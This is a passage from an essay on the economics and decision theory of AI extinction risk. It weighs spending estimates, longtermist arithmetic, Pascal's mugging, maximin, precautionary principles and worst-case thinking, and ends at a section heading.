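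The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption without giving evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600 worlds, so the margin for error is modest, although their best guess is 5 in 1,000.

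Most of the money would also go to biology. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures could pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks as bad as Covid, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. AI gets at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so we can infer little about the AI part from whether the whole package pays for itself. To pay for itself at the same rate, the AI part would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

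In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) studies AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. He starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person (about $85,000).

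How much of this people should actually spend depends on what the money buys. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (about 180), and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of GDP. Jones regards those inputs as low. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, money can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

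Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was nothing, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the cutoff is about 0.24%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the period to 2100, so their figure for the next decade is presumably below the cutoff.

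A sceptic could therefore use Jones's model to defend spending nothing, but Jones is pessimistic about what the first few billions would achieve. In his main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower risk by at least 20 times as much, though they spread it over three dangers. Neither assumption rests on much evidence. A sensible programme would fund its best projects first, so the first billions should do more good than later ones. A small budget could then be worthwhile even where Jones's formula gives an optimal budget of zero.

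Making AI safer may also mean giving up some of its benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. Suppose AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who valued every doubling of their income equally would accept a 33% risk. If extra income mattered less to them as they grew richer, the acceptable risk would fall to 2% or lower, because more consumption would do little to make up for a shorter life. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because their lower risk of dying from disease would help offset the risk of dying from AI.

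That calculation is a reason to hesitate before a long ban, which would delay the cures, but it gives little reason to oppose safety research that doesn't slow development. It also includes only the interests of people now alive, so it omits the future generations that extinction would prevent and deaths from cancer would not.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

If Jones counts just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, the best amount of spending in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. *Longtermists*, who hold that the far future matters enormously, count many more generations. In 2013, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

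With numbers like these, almost any sacrifice by people alive today looks justified. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for measures such as underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and to spend beyond that only as much as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year for future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough to build large refuges.

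In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts that future lives count in full but disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom assumes that once humanity has escaped one danger, it will survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists think the risk this century is 15–20%. If it stayed at 20%, we could expect about 4 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save about 40 of them, compared with about 80 of the people alive now.

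*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, draws out a stranger consequence. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of a century of human life. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one, so getting through is worth *v*/*r*. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *fr*. Its value is therefore

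*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

and *r* has disappeared. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a greater danger also means a shorter future to protect. Nothing we do about this century's risk alone can be worth more than one century.

The conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. Longtermists often believe in a *time of perils*, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks this is their best reply but that the evidence for it is weak. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. His point matters because even a small chance of very low risk can account for most of humanity's expected lifespan. Suppose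 there is only a 10% chance that the risk will soon fall to 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity would last about 10,000 centuries on average if it did, so this chance alone adds about 1,000 centuries to the expected total. Thorstad therefore needs to be quite sure that the risk will never fall so low, which is hard to defend. But the longtermists' total depends on a guess about dangers thousands of centuries away.

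Thorstad's other objection is that people may stop having enough children to sustain the population. Birth rates are already below replacement in most rich countries. If the global rate settled at 1.66 children per woman, one projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no disaster struck. Demographers can't predict that far ahead with any confidence, but Bostrom's total is more than 300,000 times as large as this projection.

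These corrections can change a decision. An earlier study considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one of its three models, this would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad allowed for a total extinction risk of 20% per century and assumed that the money would reduce only this century's risk, which raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. A charity that can save a year of life for about $100 has better uses for its money, but a rich government might still pay, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

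Thorstad's objections do not weaken the main results of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, which give little or no weight to future generations.

### When expected loss has no finite value

Bostrom's total is enormous but finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some dangers has no finite value. His argument is now known as the *dismal theorem*.

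It concerns how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. Suppose a disaster could cost 2, 4, 8 or 16 billion dollars, and so on without limit, and that each loss is half as probable as the one before. The expected loss, in billions, is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows for ever. If each loss were instead only a quarter as probable as the one before, the terms would shrink and the sum would settle at 3. Distributions in which extreme outcomes become rare slowly have *fat tails*.

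Weitzman expects fat tails because we have to learn about the world from limited evidence. Suppose the town engineer knows that each year's highest water level follows a bell curve, and knows exactly how wide the curve is. Extreme floods are then extremely rare. If she has to estimate the width from ten years of records, she must allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks, and so give extreme floods a much higher probability. In Weitzman's model, the loss of welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

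In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. These conditions concern both the uncertainty and people's preferences, and many uncertain situations don't meet them. He agrees, though, that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal.

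Extinction doesn't meet these conditions if we count only present lives, because the loss has a ceiling. At $10 million each, 8.3 billion lives come to $83 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that is an expected loss of $83 million, about the price of a large passenger jet. But a ceiling doesn't remove Weitzman's problem completely, because the answer can depend mostly on where somebody decided to put it. If the series above stopped after 10 terms, the expected loss would be about 10, and if it stopped after 40, it would be about 40.

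### Pascal's mugging

The method goes badly wrong when someone can claim the stakes are as large as he likes. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If he names a large enough number, the expected loss from refusing will exceed five dollars.

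The natural answer is to believe him less the more people he threatens to kill, but Yudkowsky worries that belief may not fall fast enough to offset the larger threat. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. Its usual mathematical versions give less probability to claims that take longer to describe, but a short description can specify a very large number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. The extra symbol makes the threat vastly worse, but under those rules it makes the claim only slightly less probable.

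Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* retells the story as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. The mugger forgot his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a larger payment the next day. Pascal refuses because the man will almost certainly not come back. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and raises the offer.

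Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger can deliver. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life is then worth 1,000 days in expectation, which Pascal values more than his wallet. In general, if Pascal values the wallet at *w* and believes the promise with probability *p*, the mugger only has to offer more than *w*/*p*. The mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal can't object that infinities produce paradoxes, and he hands over the wallet.

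The possibilities cancel, as they did for the dropped pencil, only if some other magician is exactly as likely to punish people who pay muggers as this mugger is to keep his word. With stakes this large, the slightest difference in probability determines whether to pay. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* also removes the magic from the story. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, arguing from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minuscule chance that a small act today will affect it.

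### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Most people feel sure that Pascal made a mistake, but it is hard to find a rule that avoids it without creating another problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for valuing uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features.

Suppose you are guaranteed one more year of healthy life. Somebody offers to exchange it for a 99% chance of ten years, and you accept. He then offers to exchange that for a 98.01% chance of a hundred years. Each exchange multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by only 1%, so each seems worth accepting. But after about 2,060 exchanges, you have given up a guaranteed year for a one-in-a-billion chance of an unimaginably long life.

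Someone who accepts the result is *reckless*, in Beckstead and Thomas's term, and would give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a big enough prize. Someone who stops along the way is *timid*, because he refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining possibility is to approve of every exchange but still prefer the certain year to the final ticket. Such a person has circular preferences, so a trader could take him through the same exchanges again and again, charging a small fee at each step.

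Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples of both extremes. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate tomorrow's lottery win.

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) that recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, is the least bad choice, because anyone who rejects it must accept something worse. For instance, we might avoid fanaticism by supposing that extra happiness counts for less as the total amount of happiness in history grows. But then whether a gamble is worth taking depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A donor would need to find out about the Egyptians' lives before choosing a charity, although nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism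 must often reject a ranking of gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

Wilkinson's view also has consequences that are hard to accept. In *Summary*, Harris describes a donor with £1,500, enough to save a life by providing mosquito nets. She could instead support a plan to simulate human brains on computers and so extend valuable life indefinitely. The plan is probably physically impossible, but if the possible benefit is large enough, Wilkinson's rule requires her to fund it and let somebody die of malaria. Under the same rule, she would have no principled reason to refuse her wallet to a mugger who claims that enough is at stake.

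Bradley Monton takes the opposite side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He discusses the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles the prize with every toss. The expected prize is the same endless sum, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, so a person who follows expected value should pay everything he owns to play once, even though he will almost certainly end up poor. Monton concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

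Monton's rule solves Pascal's problem, but *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes its drawbacks. People who follow the rule treat all the risks they ignore alike, however much those risks differ in probability or severity. Their decisions also depend on how they describe the world. Suppose a driver ignores any chance below one in a million, and each trip carries a one-in-two-million chance of death. If she considers each trip separately, she never fastens her seat belt, although her risk over 40,000 trips adds up to about 2%. Someone could dismiss almost any danger in the same way by dividing it into enough separate scenarios.

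A defender of the rule can answer that a driver should consider a lifetime of driving rather than one trip. That is sensible, but the rule doesn't determine which description to use or where to set the threshold. Monton's argument is strong for the mugger, where any plausible threshold gives the same answer, but much weaker for a risk of one in 100,000.

### Whether AI risk is a mugging

People who warn about AI can sound like the mugger, since they ask for money now and warn of an immense loss that nobody can verify. The resemblance matters only if the probability is also minuscule. Healthy people in their thirties buy life insurance although their chance of dying in a given year is only one or two in 1,000. An American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,000 a year, and hardly anyone considers it fanatical to require airbags. A 10% or even a 1% chance of extinction is far higher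 than any risk people normally ignore.

The table gives the value of removing a tenth of the risk, at $10 million a life and without discounting. It counts only the 340 million people in the United States.

| Probability of extinction | American lives saved in expectation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $340 billion |
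| 1 in 10,000 | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| 1 in a million | 34 | $340 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.034 | $340,000 |

The top figure is more than the country produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Values that economists derive from small risks stop making sense for very large ones, which is why Jones's model allows for people becoming poorer as they spend. A one-in-a-billion chance justifies spending very little, so someone who counts only present lives can refuse to spend billions on it without having to resolve Pascal's mugging. That problem arises only when a tiny probability comes with an astronomical loss, such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. At one in a billion, the expected loss would still be 10 million lives, and what to do would depend on whether Wilkinson or Monton is right.

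A danger can also be large while one person's influence on it is tiny. If a donor's gift lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would save about eight people alive today in expectation. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one life, so a gift of about $40,000 would save as many lives per dollar, in expectation, as bed nets. Under Monton's rule, the donor might ignore so small a chance, since the gift will almost certainly make no difference. But if every donor reasoned like that, nobody would fund a programme that might work. The problem is smaller for a government that can fund the whole programme, because its effect on the risk is larger.

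So the case for spending depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe, but it also needs some reason to think the money will reduce that probability. A sceptic who compares the warnings to a mugging has to defend a probability like one in a billion, which takes extraordinary confidence. If he allows a 0.1% chance that his argument is mistaken, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, his estimate rises to 1 in 100,000. Removing a tenth of that risk would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone, which would justify a good deal of research but not spending Jones's 15.8% of GDP.

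## Rules that plan for the worst case

All of these sums start from a probability, and people's estimates for AI range from almost zero to more than 90%. Some decision rules don't need a probability. The simplest is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options:

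| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | You receive $100 | Somebody shoots you |
| B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

Anyone who follows maximin chooses B. But if option A carried only a one-in-ten-million chance of a bullet, many people would sensibly take the $100, since they run similar risks driving to a shop. Defenders of maximin therefore reserve it for *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight described it in 1921.

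The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. Sunstein (2024) lists Rawls's three conditions in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*: the chooser cannot assign probabilities with any confidence, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives with outcomes he could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

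Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, doubts that many real decisions fit a worst-case rule. People could hardly accept extinction. But he says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which most people care about.

He also thinks officials are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can often say that a risk is above 1% but below 5%, and that may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they can approve it without a more precise estimate. The same reasoning applies to AI. Cutting a 0.1% risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth $340 billion to Americans alone, so someone who is sure the risk is at least 0.1% can support a $10 billion programme that would do this, without deciding whether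 the true figure is 0.1% or 10%.

Maximin also provides no way to rank options when each could lead to human extinction. The worst outcome of building advanced AI is that everyone dies, but that may also be the worst outcome of not building it, perhaps because of a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. Under maximin, the two options would then be equally bad, even if extinction were much more likely under one of them.

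Even where maximin gives an answer, the answer can be foolish. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring benefits of $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, although a rich country would hardly notice the loss. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to eliminate. After eliminating one, the society might have no money left to deal with a terrible but less than catastrophic danger that has a 90% chance of happening.

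An earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but Sunstein does not reject it completely. He finds it attractive when one option has a far worse worst case than the other and people lose little by avoiding that option. When a catastrophe is a real possibility and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, he thinks strong protection is reasonable, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

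### Weak and strong precaution

Governments more often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that call for protection against a serious harm before anyone has proved it. The rules differ so much that a person can consistently accept one and reject another. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a range from weak to strong. The 1992 Rio Declaration, near the weak end, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on the protection of the seas went further and declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should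 stop the activity.

The law professor Richard Stewart sorts the principle into four versions. The table adds an example for AI to each.

| Version | What it requires | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm must not prevent regulation | Companies report dangerous incidents before anyone has proved a risk of extinction |
| Margin of safety | Activity stays well below the level at which harm appears | Companies stop giving a model more freedom well before the point where tests show danger |
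| Best available technology | Whoever creates the possible harm uses the best protection, or shows there is no appreciable risk | Every developer uses the best known security against theft of its models |
| Prohibition | The activity is banned unless its supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody builds superintelligence until its developers show it is safe |

Sunstein considers the weak versions a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that we should take no steps that have economic costs until we are sure global warming is a problem. Someone who opposes every rule on AI until a system has shown that it can kill everyone makes the same mistake. The strong versions are the ones worth debating, and the best-known argument for them comes from the mathematics of gambling.

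### The argument from ruin

In each round of a game, a gambler who stakes all his money has a 90% chance of increasing it by half and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average, each round multiplies his money by 1.35, so by expected value he should keep staking all he has. If 100 gamblers each play 20 rounds, their average fortune will be about 400 times what they started with, but about 88 of them will be bankrupt and the other 12 will have all the money. The average is a poor guide for a single gambler because he can't play again once he is bankrupt.

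Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that humanity is in the position of the single gambler. Nassim Taleb is a former trader famous for writing about rare, extreme events. He and his colleagues call a loss that ends the game *ruin*. They object to treating small risks of ruin as one-off events, because people who survive one such risk have the same reason to take the next, and will eventually be ruined.

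If *p* is the chance of ruin each year, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1%, this comes to about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same, that each year's risk is independent of the others, and that people keep taking it. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot. If better safety methods halved the annual risk every decade, the total for the century would be about 2%. If AI were dangerous only once, during the change to systems more capable than people, the risk would not accumulate. Uncertainty about *p* also matters. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the annual risk is 1%, and a 90% chance that there is no risk, has an average estimate of 0.1% for the first year. The formula gives 9.5% over a century for a constant annual risk of 0.1%, but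 her estimate should be 6.3%, because each safe year is some evidence that there is no risk.

Taleb and his colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion than the formula supports. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This has the same defect as maximin, because if humanity could die out whether or not it develops a technology, both options have infinite expected harm and we can't use the rule to choose between them. If we treat the harm as finite, the argument still gives a good reason not to run a risk of extinction repeatedly, but we have to weigh that risk against what people would lose by avoiding it.

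They limit the rule to harm that could spread through the whole world and never be undone. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because even a terrible accident at a power station would be mostly local. They call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones. Sunstein, writing ten years later, says that both technologies now look badly out of date as examples for strong precaution, and points out that banning such crops could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. AI fits the description of a danger that can spread better than either of them, since software can be copied across the world in minutes, but that is also true of harmless software. The ruin argument applies only for people who already accept, on other grounds, that AI could destroy humanity.

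### When every choice carries a risk

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that, applied consistently, it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. The principle tells us to avoid anything that might cause serious harm, but doing nothing might also cause serious harm. A government that forbids a new drug until its makers have proved it safe protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Approving the drug without that proof also breaks the rule, because the side effects might be serious.

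He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never had, trust nature more than new technology, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. A killer robot is easy to picture, but we can't identify the people harmed when a cure arrives ten years late. This could make people too cautious about AI. But they could also be too careless because the danger sounds absurd, so we can't tell from the psychology which mistake a particular person is making.

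In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two narrower principles of precaution. Regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. They should also take special precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. A companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), also gives a political reason for precaution. Politicians put off precautions for too long because the costs come immediately, while the benefits may not appear until the distant future.

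Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of causing irreversible damage of 100. Its expected value is 95% of 20 minus 5% of 100, or 14, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If a year of study would reveal whether it is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 18, waiting is worth 95% of 18, or 17.1. The option to wait therefore adds 3.1, even though the technology is probably safe and worth having.

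Either of two changes would make launching now the better choice. If people could withdraw the technology as soon as it went wrong and lose only 10, launching now would be worth 18.5. And if they learned nothing from the year of study, waiting would be worth 12.1, because they would launch the technology anyway and face the same danger a year later. Waiting is better only when the harm is hard to undo and people will learn something in the meantime.

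### Delay and irreversibility in AI

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible step in AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. This is a good reason to test a powerful model for longer before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service. However, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that limits on open release could make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

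Slowing down all advanced AI could do much more harm. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually halve the death rate, as Jones supposes in one of his cases, a one-year delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths. To save that many people now alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the delay would lead to 620,000 more deaths, and lowering the risk by about 1 in 13,000 would be enough. The world economy is roughly $115 trillion, so losing one year of an extra percentage point of growth would also reduce income by over $1 trillion in each later year.

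At the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100, a one-year delay would therefore have to remove almost all of the risk to be justified if AI would halve deaths, but only a fiftieth of it if AI would prevent 1% of deaths. At Hubinger's 10%, the delay would have to remove about a twenty-seventh of the risk even if AI would halve deaths. These figures somewhat understate the case for delay, because most people who die each year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children with their whole lives ahead of them. They also leave out future generations.

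The deaths that delaying AI would cause are just as irreversible for the people who die. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. The useful distinction is whether people can still change their policy afterwards. A government that has delayed AI too long can end the delay, although it can't bring back the patients who died. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could correct the mistake. That favours a short delay with a definite purpose, such as the 60 to 90 days between models that Amodei proposes, over both an indefinite ban and no delay. It also favours restricting the most dangerous uses, because doctors could keep using existing models.

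### Imagination in place of analysis

The security expert Bruce Schneier's 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking* defines the practice as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. After a conference panel described its nightmare scenarios, Schneier said that his was people continuing to talk about their nightmare scenarios. He complains in the essay that worst-case thinking "substitutes imagination for thinking, speculation for risk analysis, and fear for reason".

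Like Sunstein, he objects that worst-case thinkers count the dangers of only one option. A nuclear power station could melt down, but without it we could run out of power and society could collapse. Worst-case thinking can therefore support any position. He also objects that worst-case thinkers demand proof that the nightmare is impossible, and that their method rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine.

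His best-known example is the American invasion of Iraq. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that late in 2001 Dick Cheney, then vice president, discussed the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance of it, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". According to Suskind, this principle guided the government's campaign against terrorism, including the decision to invade Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war killed more than 100,000 civilians. In *Nightmare Scenario*, Evans (2012) considers the doctrine one of the clearest examples of worst-case thinking.

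A 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A war that prevented the attack but killed 50,000 people would be 50 times worse, yet someone who treated the 1% as a certainty would conclude that the war saved 50,000 lives. The 1% chance did justify a serious investigation in Pakistan, because investigating would not kill anyone.

Calculations of expected loss avoid this error because they count a 1% risk as 1%. Taleb and his colleagues come much closer to it when they treat a risk of ruin as inevitable. They would mostly use their rule to stop people from creating new dangers, which is less likely to start a war, but somebody has to enforce a ban. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed country could itself start a catastrophe, so Schneier's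 warning about "dangerous escalation" should be taken seriously here.

Schneier dislikes what he calls "possibilistic thinking", in which people speculate about what could go wrong because they can't tell what is likely to. The sociologist Lee Clarke defends it in *Worst Cases* (2006). He argues that disasters are normal and that planners who consider only probable events will overlook weaknesses, so they should think about possibilities as well as probabilities. A hospital manager who asks what would happen if mains power and the backup generator failed together may discover that both depend on equipment in the same basement, which could flood. She can discover this, and see that moving the generator upstairs might be worth the money, without knowing how likely a flood is.

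Ignoring risks that nobody can quantify is also dangerous. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the American nuclear regulator, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reports because it could not put a number on the risk. Schneier (2009), in *Imagining Threats*, accepts part of Lee Clarke's case, granting that inventing scenarios can lead to new insights. But he warns that a long list of imagined dangers makes people think the world is riskier, even when they know the list is absurd. Imagining what could happen therefore helps to find weaknesses, but it is a bad way to decide how much to spend on them.

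The philosopher Huw Price thinks people confuse those two tasks when they dismiss AI risk. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. Emergency departments examine many people with harmless chest pain because they must not miss a heart attack. In 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers warned that the cold could damage its seals, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

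Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a very rough upper limit for an acceptable risk from AI. Even that risk would mean 830 expected deaths if everyone's life were at stake. He makes a strong case for investigating the danger, but that doesn't justify every measure against it. Similarly, emergency doctors give most patients with chest pain an inexpensive test, but perform open-chest surgery on very few.

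Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it against the status quo. He was thinking of new security measures. But superintelligence would be a far bigger change than a rule delaying it, so his principle seems to put at least part of the burden on the companies.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Even cheap precautions might do damage if talk about them draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Heaven and Harford both fear this, and Richards and his colleagues argue it most fully. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another's choice of what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers must get less attention. They compare AI with asteroids, which could also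 end humanity but get relatively little money because a strike is so unlikely. They would keep some research on extinction, especially where it also helps with present problems such as manipulation by AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The two political scientists randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines and introductions in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. People in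 the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated capability, likelihood and impact separately.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only result in favour of the theory that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms came from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third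 experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. But reading a few headlines in an online survey is very different from seeing months of news coverage, and voters' worries are only one influence on what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and laws before and after extinction became a major topic, and separate its effects from those of other changes.

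That would be difficult, because extinction talk and investment in AI grew at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused both, which is a simpler explanation than a distraction campaign. The paper accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down present harms.

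Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction had not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Coxon's resignation, ten months after the paper appeared, got people's attention for a few weeks, which falls short of the lasting action they meant.

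### A rule that both sides could accept

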